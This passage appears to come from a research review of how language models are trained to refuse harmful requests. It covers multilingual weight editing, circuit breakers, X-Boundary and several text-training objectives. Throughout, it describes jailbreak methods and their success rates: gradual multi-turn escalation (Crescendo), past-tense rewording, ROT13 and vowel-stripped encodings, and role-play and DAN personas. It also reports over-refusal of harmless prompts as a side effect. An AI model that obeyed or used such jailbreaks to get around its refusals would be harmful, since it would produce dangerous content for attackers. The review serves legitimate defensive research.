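Several studies in Lemofouet and colleagues' review suggest that the quality of multilingual safety data matters more than the quantity. In Hindi, 40,000 filtered preference examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Another group trained open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, which improved resistance to jailbreaks in high- and low-resource languages. But when it left ambiguous refusals in the training data, jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 points. For Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, supervised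 fine-tuning followed by a method that needs no answer pairs reduced toxicity by 99 percent.

### Sparse weight editing

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, changed a model so that harmful requests in other languages produce activations like those produced by harmful requests in English. They first identified safety neurons, units in the feed-forward networks whose activations differ strongly between harmful and harmless requests. High-resource languages shared many of these neurons, more than low-resource languages did. Amplifying the English safety neurons reduced harmful answers in several languages, but unevenly.

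Their method then edits the weights that feed these neurons. Let X_low be the inputs to the neurons on harmful requests in a low-resource language, and let D be the difference between the neurons' English activations and their current ones. The method finds the weight change ΔW that minimizes

$$\lVert X_{low}\,\Delta W - D\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert X_{safe}\,\Delta W\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2$$

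The first term reduces the gap in activations to English. The second keeps activations on harmless requests, X_safe, from changing, and the third keeps the edit small. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, which are (2, 1) for a harmful Bengali request and (0, 3) for a harmless one, and its activation on the harmful request is 4 too low. Adding 2 to the first weight raises the activation by 4 on the harmful request and by 0 on the harmless one. A formula gives the best edit directly, so the method needs no gradient training.

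Liang and colleagues translated 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and used the safety classifier Qwen3Guard to flag unsafe answers. The table combines their counts for English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Bengali and Hebrew.

| Unsafe answers (%) | Original | Weight editing | MPO | MPO and editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.5 | 19.8 | 21.1 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.5 | 8.2 | 10.3 | 6.9 |
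| Qwen2-0.5B | 61.6 | 47.3 | 33.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 22.7 | 12.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 |

Weight editing did better than MPO on both Llama models and worse on all five Qwen models. This is one of the few multilingual comparisons between a method that fits hidden states directly and one that trains on outputs, and neither is better overall. Combining the two gave the lowest rate on six of the seven models, so the edit seems to correct something that MPO does not.

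The edit worked least well in the languages where the models gave the most unsafe answers. In Bengali it removed between 16 and 41 percent of them, depending on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the number of unsafe answers fell from 98 to 60 in Bengali and from 16 to 3 in English. Both Llama models became slightly worse in Hebrew, giving 6 and 7 more unsafe answers.

In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, two details of the edit made little difference. Choosing the neurons with a simple probe brought the average down to 14.9 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the published method, and limiting the edit to 4 independent directions worked about as well as allowing 512. A variant that used a different set of harmless examples failed. Its accuracy on multilingual mathematics fell from about 18 percent to 0.1 percent, and the classifier flagged 69 percent of its answers as unsafe, so severe damage doesn't always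 make a model look safer.

Liang and colleagues call their test zero-shot because they didn't use any of the test requests to calculate the edit. But they did use other harmful and harmless requests translated into the target languages. Applying the method to Bengali therefore requires harmful requests in Bengali, though not safe answers.

### Shared safety neurons and pathways

Zhang et al. and Miao et al. also look inside the model, but only to choose which weights to train. They then train those weights with the ordinary SFT loss on safe English answers and their translations, so the resulting refusal is token-supervised in the sense used here.

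Zhang and colleagues switched off neurons in the attention modules one at a time and measured how far the model's output embedding moved. In each layer, they took the 3 percent of neurons with the largest effect on jailbreak prompts and excluded any that were also in the top 3 percent on ordinary prompts. The neurons left for each language are its safety neurons, and any that are also in the English set are its shared safety neurons. Training updates all the English safety neurons, about 0.5 percent of the model's weights, so that the model learns to use more of them in other languages.

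Miao and colleagues instead looked for connections between layers in the feed-forward networks. They linked two safety neurons in adjacent layers if the neurons tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first noticeably changed the second. A chain of these links is a safety pathway, and a pathway is shared if it appears in both English and another language.

Both groups disabled the shared parts to test whether refusal depends on them. In languages other than English, disabling the shared neurons raised Llama-3.1's ASR on AdvBench-x from 34.3 to 40.7 percent, while disabling random neurons had no effect. Disabling the shared pathways raised it from 31.4 to 52.7 percent. On Qwen3-8B, disabling the shared pathways raised ASR from 32.5 to 91.7 percent, higher than the 82.7 percent Miao and colleagues measured after disabling all of a language's pathways, including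 the shared ones. Refusal evidently depends on the shared parts, but the effects of disabling pathways are not simply additive.

To find out whether choosing the right weights helps, both groups also trained random weights and the whole model.

| MultiJail ASR (%) | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zhang and colleagues** | | | |
| Original model | 10.93 | 31.47 | 19.86 |
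| Random neurons | 5.12 | 13.06 | 19.46 |
| All weights | 8.84 | 3.76 | 9.25 |
| Safety neurons | 1.59 | 2.22 | 8.75 |
| **Miao and colleagues** | | | |
| Original model | 10.93 | 31.91 | 28.11 |
| Random pathways | 9.61 | 8.96 | 26.94 |
| All weights | 8.70 | 8.89 | 24.48 |
| LoRA | 2.54 | 5.94 | 24.90 |
| Safety pathways | 2.54 | 4.97 | 8.29 |

The table omits Zhang and colleagues' LoRA results because they are identical for Gemma and Llama, which must be a mistake.

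Choosing which weights to train usually helped, but most of the improvement on Llama came without it. Training random pathways in Llama removed 72 percent of the harmful answers, and LoRA's ASR was within one point of the result for the safety pathways. On Gemma, LoRA and the safety pathways had the same ASR. These results make the weak SFT result in Miao and colleagues' main comparison look odd, because SFT left Llama's MultiJail ASR at 25 percent, while LoRA with the same kind of loss brought it to 6 percent. The languages differ somewhat between the two tests, but the most likely reason is that the SFT model learned from different data.

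The large advantage of safety pathways on Qwen3 is hard to explain. The method combines two sets of pathways, and the combined set has only 265 more members than the larger of the two. Training the larger set alone gave an attack success rate of 23.5 percent, and training all the safety neurons gave 23.7 percent, yet training the combined set gave 8.3 percent. Repeating the training runs would show whether this gap is real.

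Which method is better on Llama-3.1 also depends on whose results one uses. Miao and colleagues report that pathways beat shared neurons. Zhang and colleagues' own results for shared neurons are lower, averaging 0.3 percent on AdvBench-x and 3.4 percent on MultiJail over English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali, compared with 0.9 and 4.3 percent for pathways in the same languages. On Gemma, pathways are ahead in both sets of results.

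### Transfer without target-language data

Methods that train on Bengali translations can make a model safer in Bengali without any transfer from English. Miao and colleagues derive a useful approximation that separates the two effects. Let g_E and g_B be the gradients of the safety loss on English and Bengali text, restricted to the weights in the shared pathways. Let η be the step size and α the weight of the Bengali data. One small training step changes the Bengali loss by about

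$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\left(g_E \cdot g_B + \alpha\,\lVert g_B\rVert^2\right)$$

With English data alone, α is zero, so the Bengali loss falls only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Suppose g_E is (3, 1) and g_B is (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so training on English makes Bengali slightly worse. With α at 1, the Bengali data add 5, the bracket becomes 4, and the loss falls. For a loss on hidden states, training on English alone also helps Bengali only if the English and Bengali gradients point in broadly the same direction.

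Both groups repeated their training with English data only. Each table cell lists the ASR on AdvBench-x and then on MultiJail, both averaged over languages.

| ASR (%) | Original | English data only | English and translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Gemma-2-9B | 7.77 / 10.93 | 42.88 / 23.49 | 0.33 / 1.59 |
| Neurons, Qwen3-8B | 15.60 / 19.86 | 12.20 / 21.72 | 1.13 / 8.75 |
| Neurons, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.22 / 31.47 | 7.22 / 10.98 | 0.22 / 2.22 |
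| Pathways, Gemma-2-9B | 3.80 / 12.32 | 1.16 / 3.87 | 0.19 / 2.29 |
| Pathways, Qwen3-8B | 15.17 / 22.79 | 5.88 / 23.39 | 1.82 / 8.29 |

For the pathway method on Qwen3, the table swaps the original model's two published rates because the paper's other results suggest they were printed in the wrong columns.

Training on English refusals alone transferred well on Llama but hardly at all to MultiJail on Qwen3. On Gemma it moved results in opposite directions, with ASR on AdvBench-x rising more than fivefold. That increase is strange, and a fault in the run seems more likely than a real effect of English data. Adding translations improved every result.

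Leaving one language out of training at a time is a less demanding test. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1, omitting Thai, Afrikaans, Korean, Nepali and Bengali in turn and testing the model on the omitted language. Average ASR in the omitted languages fell by 81 percent on AdvBench-x, from 31.0 to 5.8 percent, and by 76 percent on MultiJail, from 41.2 to 9.7 percent. The corresponding reductions for pathways on Gemma were 82 and 62 percent. Gemma's smallest relative reduction on MultiJail was in Afrikaans, from 4.4 to 2.9 percent. Its highest remaining ASR was in Bengali, which fell from 13.0 to 7.3 percent, compared with 4.1 percent when the training data included Bengali.

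Refusal learned from text can reach a language absent from the fine-tuning data, at least when several other languages were present. But the model may have learned to refuse from a related language. Afrikaans is close to English, and the training data used in the Bengali test included Nepali, another Indo-Aryan language.

The closest comparison with RR is the English-only run on Llama-3.1, which reduced the attack success rate by 76 percent on AdvBench-x and 65 percent on MultiJail. RR reduced it by an average of 82 percent over six languages on Llama-3. The two experiments used different Llama versions, languages, requests and judges, so a gap of this size does not show that the loss on hidden states is better.

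## Testing on multi-turn conversations

A user can also ask for something harmful one piece at a time. The lottery email might come at the end of a long conversation in which no single message looks like a request for fraud. To refuse, a model has to recognize harm that depends on the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. Zou and colleagues measured RR's success against jailbreaks only in single exchanges, so we can't tell from their results whether it also works over many turns.

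A conversation also gives an attacker more chances. If a model fails on each message with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in n messages is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each message independently had a 3.8 percent chance of success, which is Llama-3's average ASR after RR, the chance of at least one success would be 32 percent over ten messages and 54 percent over twenty. Real messages aren't independent, and many ask for nothing harmful. Still, a high multi-turn ASR can partly reflect the number of attempts, so the fair comparison is with the same model's multi-turn ASR before training, not with a single-turn figure.

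### Circuit breakers against gradual escalation

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich et al., 2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its public RR version against Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually and builds on the model's own answers. A second language model ran 20 attacks on each version for each of ten harmful objectives, with up to ten turns and ten retries per attack. The attacks succeeded 64.2 percent of the time against the original model and 54.2 percent against the RR version.

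That is a relative reduction of 16 percent, compared with 90 percent on single exchanges, so the transfer ratio is only about 0.17. The estimate is rough because two of the ten objectives account for most of the drop, and the automated scores sometimes differed from the researchers' own judgments of what counted as a success.

Human attackers had already found the same weakness. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), people attacked circuit breakers and other defences over several turns. Their attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench exceeded 70 percent, whereas the defences' reported rates against automated single-turn attacks were in the single digits.

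### How the hidden states change over a conversation

To find out why Crescendo works, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a small neural network on each model's hidden states to tell whether a token came from RR's circuit-breaker set or its retain set. They took 2,400 requests with answers from each set and recorded the hidden state of every answer token, at layer 31 of the original model and layer 20 of the RR model. The classifier was right for 99.7 percent of held-out tokens in the original model and 99.9 percent in the RR model. These scores may be inflated, because the data seems to have been split randomly by token, which could put tokens from the same answer in both the training and test data.

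They then applied the classifiers to five Crescendo conversations they had written by hand, all of which had succeeded against the RR model. For each conversation, they kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns they included in the model's context. The score was the percentage of tokens in that answer that the classifier labelled harmful.

In both models, the score tended to fall as the visible conversation history grew, usually dropping sharply between one turn and two. With the full conversation visible, the hidden states of the harmful answers mostly resembled those of the benign training examples. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the same answer scored considerably higher.

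This undermines the second premise of the transfer argument, that a new input activates the features the model associates with harm. It is also a more serious problem than jailbreaks that hide harm in the prompt. Under most of those, Zou and colleagues' probes and Chua and colleagues' measurements could still detect harm once the model began to answer, but in these conversations even the harmful answer looked benign.

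The evidence is weaker for the RR model than for the original. RR training had already moved the harmful states away from their old positions, so a classifier trained on the RR model largely detects whether rerouting has happened. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose these five conversations because the attacks succeeded, so rerouting had evidently failed in them and a low score was almost guaranteed. This problem doesn't affect the original model's scores or the fall in score as the history grows.

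There is also no comparison with harmless conversations of the same length. A long history might shift hidden states for reasons unrelated to harm, and a classifier trained on single exchanges could then label the shifted states harmless. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may measure something other than how the model represents harm.

The division into turns seems to matter less than what the turns contain. Putting the whole history into one user message hardly changed the scores, and the RR model still gave a harmful answer in four of the five cases. Hiding the model's earlier answers raised the score in some conversations but had little effect in others. Where the score rose, the model's own harmless-looking answers had helped make the last answer look benign.

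### What X-Boundary adds to circuit breaking

If single-turn training doesn't reach these states, an obvious remedy is to include multi-turn attacks in the training data. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *X-Boundary* for several existing methods, including RR. They also proposed a new hidden-state loss because they found that the existing methods made models refuse too many benign requests.

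X-Boundary keeps RR's two terms and adds a third. The new term uses borderline-safe examples, which are harmless questions on sensitive subjects with helpful answers, and pairs each with a refusal of a harmful request:

$$L_s = \mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(h_{new}^{refusal}, h_{original}^{borderline}))$$

The term falls to zero when the refusal's new hidden state is at a right angle to the borderline example's original one. Lu and colleagues reason that training moves harmful states towards refusal states, so separating refusals from borderline-safe examples also separates harmful content from those examples. However, RR's loss doesn't guarantee that harmful states end up near refusal states.

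Suppose the hidden state for a refusal of the lottery request is (3, 4), and the state for a helpful explanation of how lottery scams work is (4, 3). Their cosine similarity is 0.96. Moving the refusal to (−3, 4) brings it to zero. But refusals are also in the retain set, so the retain term penalizes that move by its length, 6. The balance between the terms shifts during training, as it does in RR.

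Lu and colleagues took their multi-turn data from SafeMTData, a set of 1,680 conversations whose harmful questions came from an automated attack called ActorAttack. For SFT, they trained on these conversations with refusals, and for DPO, on refusals paired with harmful answers. For RR, they added the harmful answers to Zou and colleagues' original data. According to Lu and colleagues' appendix, however, they paired each answer with a single-turn request rather than the conversation that had produced it. They used the same harmful data for X-Boundary.

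Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR) on ActorAttack, the familiar attack, followed by the average ASR on two held-out attacks, RedQueen and Crescendo. Like NPO, gradient ascent trains a model to make harmful answers less probable. It also trains the model on safe text.

| ASR (%), familiar / held-out | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5 / 29.5 | 76.0 / 50.8 | 70.0 / 44.8 | 71.5 / 49.8 |
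| SFT | 19.5 / 4.3 | 21.0 / 12.0 | 37.5 / 20.0 | 52.0 / 13.0 |
| DPO | 17.5 / 9.5 | 38.0 / 18.0 | 44.5 / 23.5 | 54.5 / 38.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.5 / 6.8 | 38.0 / 16.5 | 24.0 / 9.5 | not tested |
| RR, single-turn data only | 36.5 / 11.5 | 63.0 / 20.8 | 46.0 / 24.0 | not tested |
| RR with multi-turn data | 16.5 / 5.3 | 15.5 / 8.8 | 15.0 / 11.8 | 23.5 / 6.3 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5 / 5.5 | 17.5 / 11.8 | 16.0 / 13.8 | 25.0 / 8.5 |

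X-Boundary did not beat RR with multi-turn data on any attack or model, but it refused far fewer benign requests. On the familiar attack, the two hidden-state methods had lower attack success rates than SFT and DPO for every model, by a wide margin on Mistral and Qwen2.5-14B. Their lead was smaller on held-out attacks, where SFT did slightly better on Llama-3 and gradient ascent, another loss on output text, had the lowest rate on Mistral. Small differences in the held-out averages mean little, because the Crescendo figures move in steps of 2 points, which implies only 50 conversations.

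The methods also differed in training data and learning rate. RR and X-Boundary kept Zou and colleagues' single-turn harmful examples, while SFT and DPO used the multi-turn set. SFT also trained on ordinary instructions, and DPO may have too. DPO's learning rate was one-fiftieth of SFT's, which could explain why DPO helped Qwen2.5-14B so little.

Even so, RR's result is impressive if the appendix describes its data accurately. RR's added data contained no harmful conversations, only answers that such conversations had produced, yet RR resisted multi-turn attacks about as well as SFT or better. This supports the idea that training on the hidden states of a harmful answer can carry over to different conversation histories. It also suggests that Zou and colleagues' original set may have lacked the kinds of answers that multi-turn attacks produce.

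### What the multi-turn data contributed

Two rows of the table compare the same RR loss with and without multi-turn data. Single-turn data alone achieved 21 to 52 percent of the total drop in ASR on ActorAttack and 63 to 74 percent on the held-out attacks. The multi-turn data therefore contributed a larger share of the drop on ActorAttack, the attack used to generate it.

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, single-turn RR also lowered Crescendo's ASR on Llama-3 from 34 to 18 percent. This is a relative reduction of 47 percent, compared with 16 percent in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment. However, the two experiments used different training runs, attackers and scoring, and Lu and colleagues' result reflects a difference of only about eight conversations. Circuit breakers probably carry over to conversations to some extent, but how far is uncertain.

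The separation term contributed little to the reduction in ASR. Adding it to RR with multi-turn data and borderline-safe examples left Crescendo's ASR unchanged on all three smaller models and slightly raised ActorAttack's. The exception was Mistral's ASR on RedQueen, which fell from 30 to 13.5 percent, but adding the borderline-safe examples had raised it from 11.5 to 30 percent.

The loss mattered more on two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. On the Llama-based version, RR lowered ActorAttack's ASR only from 83.5 to 77.5 percent, while SFT lowered it to 44.5 and X-Boundary to 34. But RR also barely changed the model's compliance with plain HarmBench requests, which fell from 55.4 to 52.8 percent. RR's training had evidently failed in general, so the result is weak evidence about conversations.

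### Comparisons on the same multi-turn data

In a later study, *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the same set of conversations using SFT, DPO, X-Boundary and several other methods. Half the conversations were harmful and covered five attack families. The other half were benign and similar in length and style. The table shows unsafe rates, calculated by subtracting the published safe rates from 100.

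| Unsafe answers (%), Llama-3.1-8B / Qwen3-8B | Original | SFT | DPO | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, familiar attacks | 45.5 / 50.8 | 30.6 / 40.1 | 38.4 / 19.8 | 2.1 / 32.0 |
| HarmBench, familiar attacks | 37.5 / 47.5 | 20.5 / 34.3 | 28.5 / 13.4 | 5.0 / 28.9 |
| MultiBreak | 40.2 / 76.2 | 13.0 / 50.4 | 21.0 / 16.8 | 7.0 / 32.2 |
| CoSafe | 15.1 / 17.4 | 11.5 / 11.5 | 11.7 / 2.5 | 6.4 / 11.2 |
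| Human-written (MHJ) | 62.0 / 77.7 | 44.9 / 64.4 | 53.3 / 46.4 | 48.0 / 72.6 |
| Average | 40.1 / 53.9 | 24.1 / 40.1 | 30.6 / 19.8 | 13.7 / 35.4 |

The AdvBench and HarmBench rows use new requests with attacks familiar from training, while the other three benchmarks were absent from training. X-Boundary had by far the lowest average on Llama, but DPO beat X-Boundary on every benchmark on Qwen3.

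X-Boundary's weakest results were on MHJ, the human-written conversations. On Llama, its relative reduction was 95 percent on AdvBench but 23 percent on MHJ, a transfer ratio of 0.24. SFT's ratio was 0.84, though its protection on AdvBench was much weaker. SFT led X-Boundary on MHJ by three points on Llama, which is within the margin of error, and by a clearer margin on Qwen3.

MHJ may be an unusually hard test for X-Boundary. It consists of conversations that succeeded in the 2024 human red-teaming, some of them against circuit breakers. X-Boundary shares most of its loss with RR, so it may have some of the same weaknesses. Human attacks collected without reference to any particular defence would be a fairer test.

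The reversal between Llama and Qwen3 may also come from tuning. On Llama, Ma and colleagues used each method's published settings. On Qwen3, they raised DPO's learning rate and trained it for eight passes over the data because the published settings had given almost no improvement. They did not report making the same change on Llama, where too little training could also explain DPO's modest results.

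X-Boundary needed adjustment for a different reason. Its retain term is a distance and its other terms are cosines, so their balance depends on the length of the hidden states. Typical hidden states had a length of 182 in Qwen3 and 10 in Llama-3.1. Moving a state by 10 percent of its length would make the retain term 18.2 in Qwen3 and 1 in Llama-3.1. As a result, the retain term dominated on Qwen3 until Ma and colleagues rescaled it. RR has the same imbalance, so its published settings may fail on other models too.

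Ma and colleagues' own method trains only on text, yet it had lower average rates of unsafe answers than X-Boundary on both models. Before replying, the model writes an assessment of the user's intent and a decision to comply or refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct decision on the last turn. With this reward, an average of 9.6 percent of Llama's answers and 6.6 percent of Qwen3's were unsafe, but the rates on human-written conversations were 41.5 and 24.8 percent. The method also made both models refuse more benign requests, but its results show that strong multi-turn protection doesn't require a loss on hidden states.

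### Training on single exchanges only

If refusal trained on hidden states generalizes further, it should help in multi-turn conversations even when the training data contain none. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training every method on the same 400 single-turn examples. Averaged over seven multi-turn attacks, the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B was 59.9 percent before this training, 60.3 percent after SFT, 58.9 percent after DPO and 60.9 percent after X-Boundary.

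None of these methods helped, but this isn't a good test of transfer because there was little protection to transfer. Against familiar single-turn attacks, X-Boundary lowered GCG's attack success rate only from 18.6 to 12.8 percent and raised AutoDAN's from 2.5 to 7.4 percent.

TRACE, the new method in the same paper, lowered the multi-turn average to 27.1 percent with a loss on output tokens. It gives more weight to tokens that lead towards a refusal. To find them, it compares the original model with a copy from which the refusal direction has been removed. For each token j of a safe answer, r_j is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, and the score also includes later tokens:

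$$G_j = r_j + 0.5\,G_{j+1}$$

Suppose r is 0.5 for "I", 4 for "cannot" and 1 for "help" in a three-token refusal. The scores are 2.75, 4.5 and 1, so the score for "I" also reflects the refusal that follows it. Another term in the loss makes harmful answers less probable. When the comparison copy was identical to the original model, the multi-turn average rose to 42.1 percent, so information from hidden states apparently improved a loss that acts on text. Using an identical copy also disrupted the normalization of the weights, which may explain part of the increase.

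These figures need independent confirmation because the published tables contain repeated values. The results for the untrained Qwen-3.5-27B match those for Llama-3.1-8B to two decimal places on all seven multi-turn attacks. X-Boundary's MHJ and GCG rates are also identical for two other models. At least some entries must be copying errors, but it isn't clear which.

### Varying the loss and the data separately

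The simplest informative experiment would train one model four ways, once for each combination of loss type and data type. Lu and colleagues' held-out results for Llama-3 cover three of the four combinations.

| Held-out ASR (%) | Single-turn data | Multi-turn data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | missing | 4.3 |
| RR | 11.5 | 5.3 |

The missing result, SFT on single-turn data, matters most for the transfer claim. If SFT left the ASR at 25 percent, RR's loss would have made up for much of the missing multi-turn data. If SFT lowered it to 10 percent, the loss would have made little difference with either kind of data.

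The four versions would also need equal amounts of training data. Lu and colleagues added multi-turn examples to RR's existing set, so their comparison changes the number of examples as well as their type. Replacing some single-turn examples with multi-turn ones would avoid this. A further comparison could use the same harmful answers with and without their conversations, to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the conversation history.

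The attacker should use attack families that are missing from the training data and adapt its messages to each trained model. Ma and colleagues instead replayed fixed user messages. If a trained model answers an early message differently, the later messages may no longer make sense, and the attack can fail even if the model would have complied with a better follow-up.

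## Testing on unfamiliar formats and tool use

A harmful request can take different forms with the same aim, and each form tests something different. Someone could ask about the lottery scam in the past tense, write the request in a simple code, or tell an agent with an email tool to send the message. The model may no longer recognize a rephrased request as harmful, while an encoded request can succeed only if the model can decode it. A tool call also changes the output, since the model has to produce a structured command instead of prose.

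### Requests in the past tense

The best-known test of simple rephrasing is *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024), though the models it tested are now outdated. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 versions of each. They counted an attack as successful if at least one version drew a harmful answer. They repeated the test with the future tense.

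| ASR (%) | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense | Past tense, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 11 | 27 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 5 | 53 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 25 | 74 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 59 | 74 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 61 | 88 | 65 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 94 | 98 | 56 |

GPT-4 judged the first three columns and Llama-3-70B the last. Allowing 20 attempts inflates the rates, but a single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57 percent of requests to GPT-4o. The future-tense column helps separate the effect of tense from that of rewording in general. Tense mattered a lot for Claude and hardly at all for R2D2, the adversarially trained Mistral model, which failed on both tenses. Llama-3's low rates are partly due to its system prompt, which included an instruction to avoid harmful content.

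The second judge put the success rate 18 to 42 points lower. Its instructions required specific details, and a question about history may draw a more general answer than a request for help would, so some of the apparent failures to refuse are probably answers of little use to a criminal.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest, without having measured hidden states, that a model's hidden states for the same idea are similar across languages but distinct across tenses. If they are right, refusal trained on the hidden states of present-tense requests could fail to generalize to past-tense ones, just as refusal trained on text does. They also mention RR as a possible remedy, because it can act on the harmful answer however the question is phrased. Both ideas can hold if changing the tense alters the request's hidden states more than the answer's.

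They did not test RR, and no later work seems to have tested a representation-trained model on past-tense requests. The closest evidence is RR's result against PAIR, the rewording attack it helped least against, so it would be unwise to assume RR closes the gap.

Text training did close the past-tense gap once the data included past-tense refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of 394 past-tense questions, derived from 50 of the requests, and tested it on the other 50. When the training data was 2 percent refusals and 98 percent ordinary conversations, the ASR fell from 74 to 24 percent. With 5 percent refusals it fell to zero, but the model then refused 22 percent of borderline harmless requests, up from 3 percent. The model learned to refuse past-tense versions of requests it had not been fine-tuned on, so the original failure came at least partly from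 missing training examples.

### Encoded requests after three kinds of text training

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training objectives that use text on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The first was ordinary SFT on 4,000 prompts from the BeaverTails safety dataset and 16,000 harmless instructions. The second, reasoning-augmented SFT, used the same prompts but trained the model to explain why a request is safe or harmful before answering or refusing. GPT-4o wrote the explanations used for training. The third was ORPO, which adds to the SFT loss a penalty for giving a rejected answer high odds relative to the chosen one.

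Only the two kinds of SFT used matched data, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the data as matched. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they trained it on 11,179 BeaverTails prompts, apparently without the harmless instructions. ORPO's lead over SFT may therefore come from training data that contained more safety examples and a higher proportion of them.

The test used harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark in seven forms, with 60 prompts in each. One form was the plain request. Four were reframings, which included role-play and the DAN persona. The other two were encodings, one in ROT13 (a letter-substitution code) and one with the vowels removed. The classifier LlamaGuard-3 judged the answers.

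| ASR over all seven forms (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.5 | 72.1 | 33.3 |
| SFT | 34.3 | 31.0 | 7.4 |
| Reasoning-augmented SFT | 6.7 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| ORPO | 1.2 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

After SFT, Llama still fulfilled 65 percent of role-play prompts and 57 percent of "happy to help" prompts, but only about 20 to 30 percent of those in the DAN, Wikipedia and encoded forms. Gemma fulfilled roughly 50 to 60 percent of reframed prompts. Reasoning lowered Llama's rates on the main reframings to 10 to 17 percent, and Gemma's highest rates to about 20 percent. ORPO stopped nearly every attack on Llama and every attack on Gemma.

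Conversely, Qwen resisted reframings fairly well from the start but fulfilled more than 70 percent of the prompts in each encoding. Nguyen and colleagues report that it remained susceptible to encoded text after every kind of training. Even with ORPO, it fulfilled 18.3 percent of the prompts with the vowels removed.

Qwen's ASR of 3.8 percent on 420 prompts after ORPO amounts to 16 harmful answers, 11 of them to prompts without vowels. Encoded text was clearly its weak point, though with only 60 prompts without vowels, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 18.3 percent ASR on them runs from about 11 to 30 percent. After SFT, Qwen gave 31 harmful answers in all. Even if all 31 were to encoded prompts, that would be 26 percent of the 120 encoded prompts, about the same as Llama's rate after SFT. Qwen was weak on encodings compared with its own results on other forms, but not obviously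 weaker than Llama.

These totals also imply a good deal of transfer. The starting Qwen model gave at least 86 harmful answers to the 120 encoded prompts. By the same reasoning, SFT removed at least 64 percent of them, reasoning-augmented SFT at least 79 percent and ORPO at least 81 percent. Nguyen and colleagues mention no encoded examples in the training data, so refusal learned from ordinary text apparently transferred to encoded text. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have made Qwen worse at decoding, or more inclined to refuse anything unusual. The second explanation is quite likely, because after SFT Qwen refused 62 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

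Small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice under matched conditions, 7 percent of its responses to a set of harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. This test also used fixed templates for its forms. On WildJailbreak's more varied prompts, reasoning-augmented SFT lowered Llama's attack success rate only from 55.5 to 45.3 percent.

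### Attention heads as an explanation

Nguyen and colleagues trace these profiles to the parts of each model that produce refusal. Their main tool is activation patching, which copies a part's activation from a run on a harmless prompt into a run on a harmful one. They measure L, the model's score for the most probable refusal token minus its score for the most probable compliance token, and calculate

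$$\Delta = \frac{L_{patched} - L_{harmful}}{L_{harmless} - L_{harmful}}$$

Suppose L is 6 for the lottery request and −4 for a harmless request. If patching one part lowers L for the lottery request to 3, Δ is (3 − 6)/(−4 − 6), or 0.3, so the part accounts for 30 percent of the difference in L between the two prompts. A negative Δ means the part works against refusal.

In Llama, the component with the largest effect after SFT was a single attention head, with a Δ of −0.33. After reasoning-augmented SFT it was a feed-forward network, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several feed-forward networks. In Qwen, feed-forward networks had the largest effect under all three objectives. Nguyen and colleagues argue that attention heads are sensitive to wording, so a model whose refusal depends on them is vulnerable to reframings. They say that relying on feed-forward networks protects Qwen from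 reframings but leaves it with a lasting weakness to encodings.

The paper's data fit this account badly. In Gemma after SFT, many parts of the model had similar effects and the top-ranked one was a feed-forward network, yet Gemma was about as vulnerable to reframings as Llama. After ORPO, Gemma's effects were spread just as evenly, but it fulfilled none of the requests. Llama after ORPO also relied on feed-forward networks, but it blocked nearly all the encoded prompts. The patching used only plain harmful and harmless requests, so it does not show which parts respond to encoded text. Changing one attention head directly did not help either, because it barely altered Gemma's ASR and made Llama's output incoherent.

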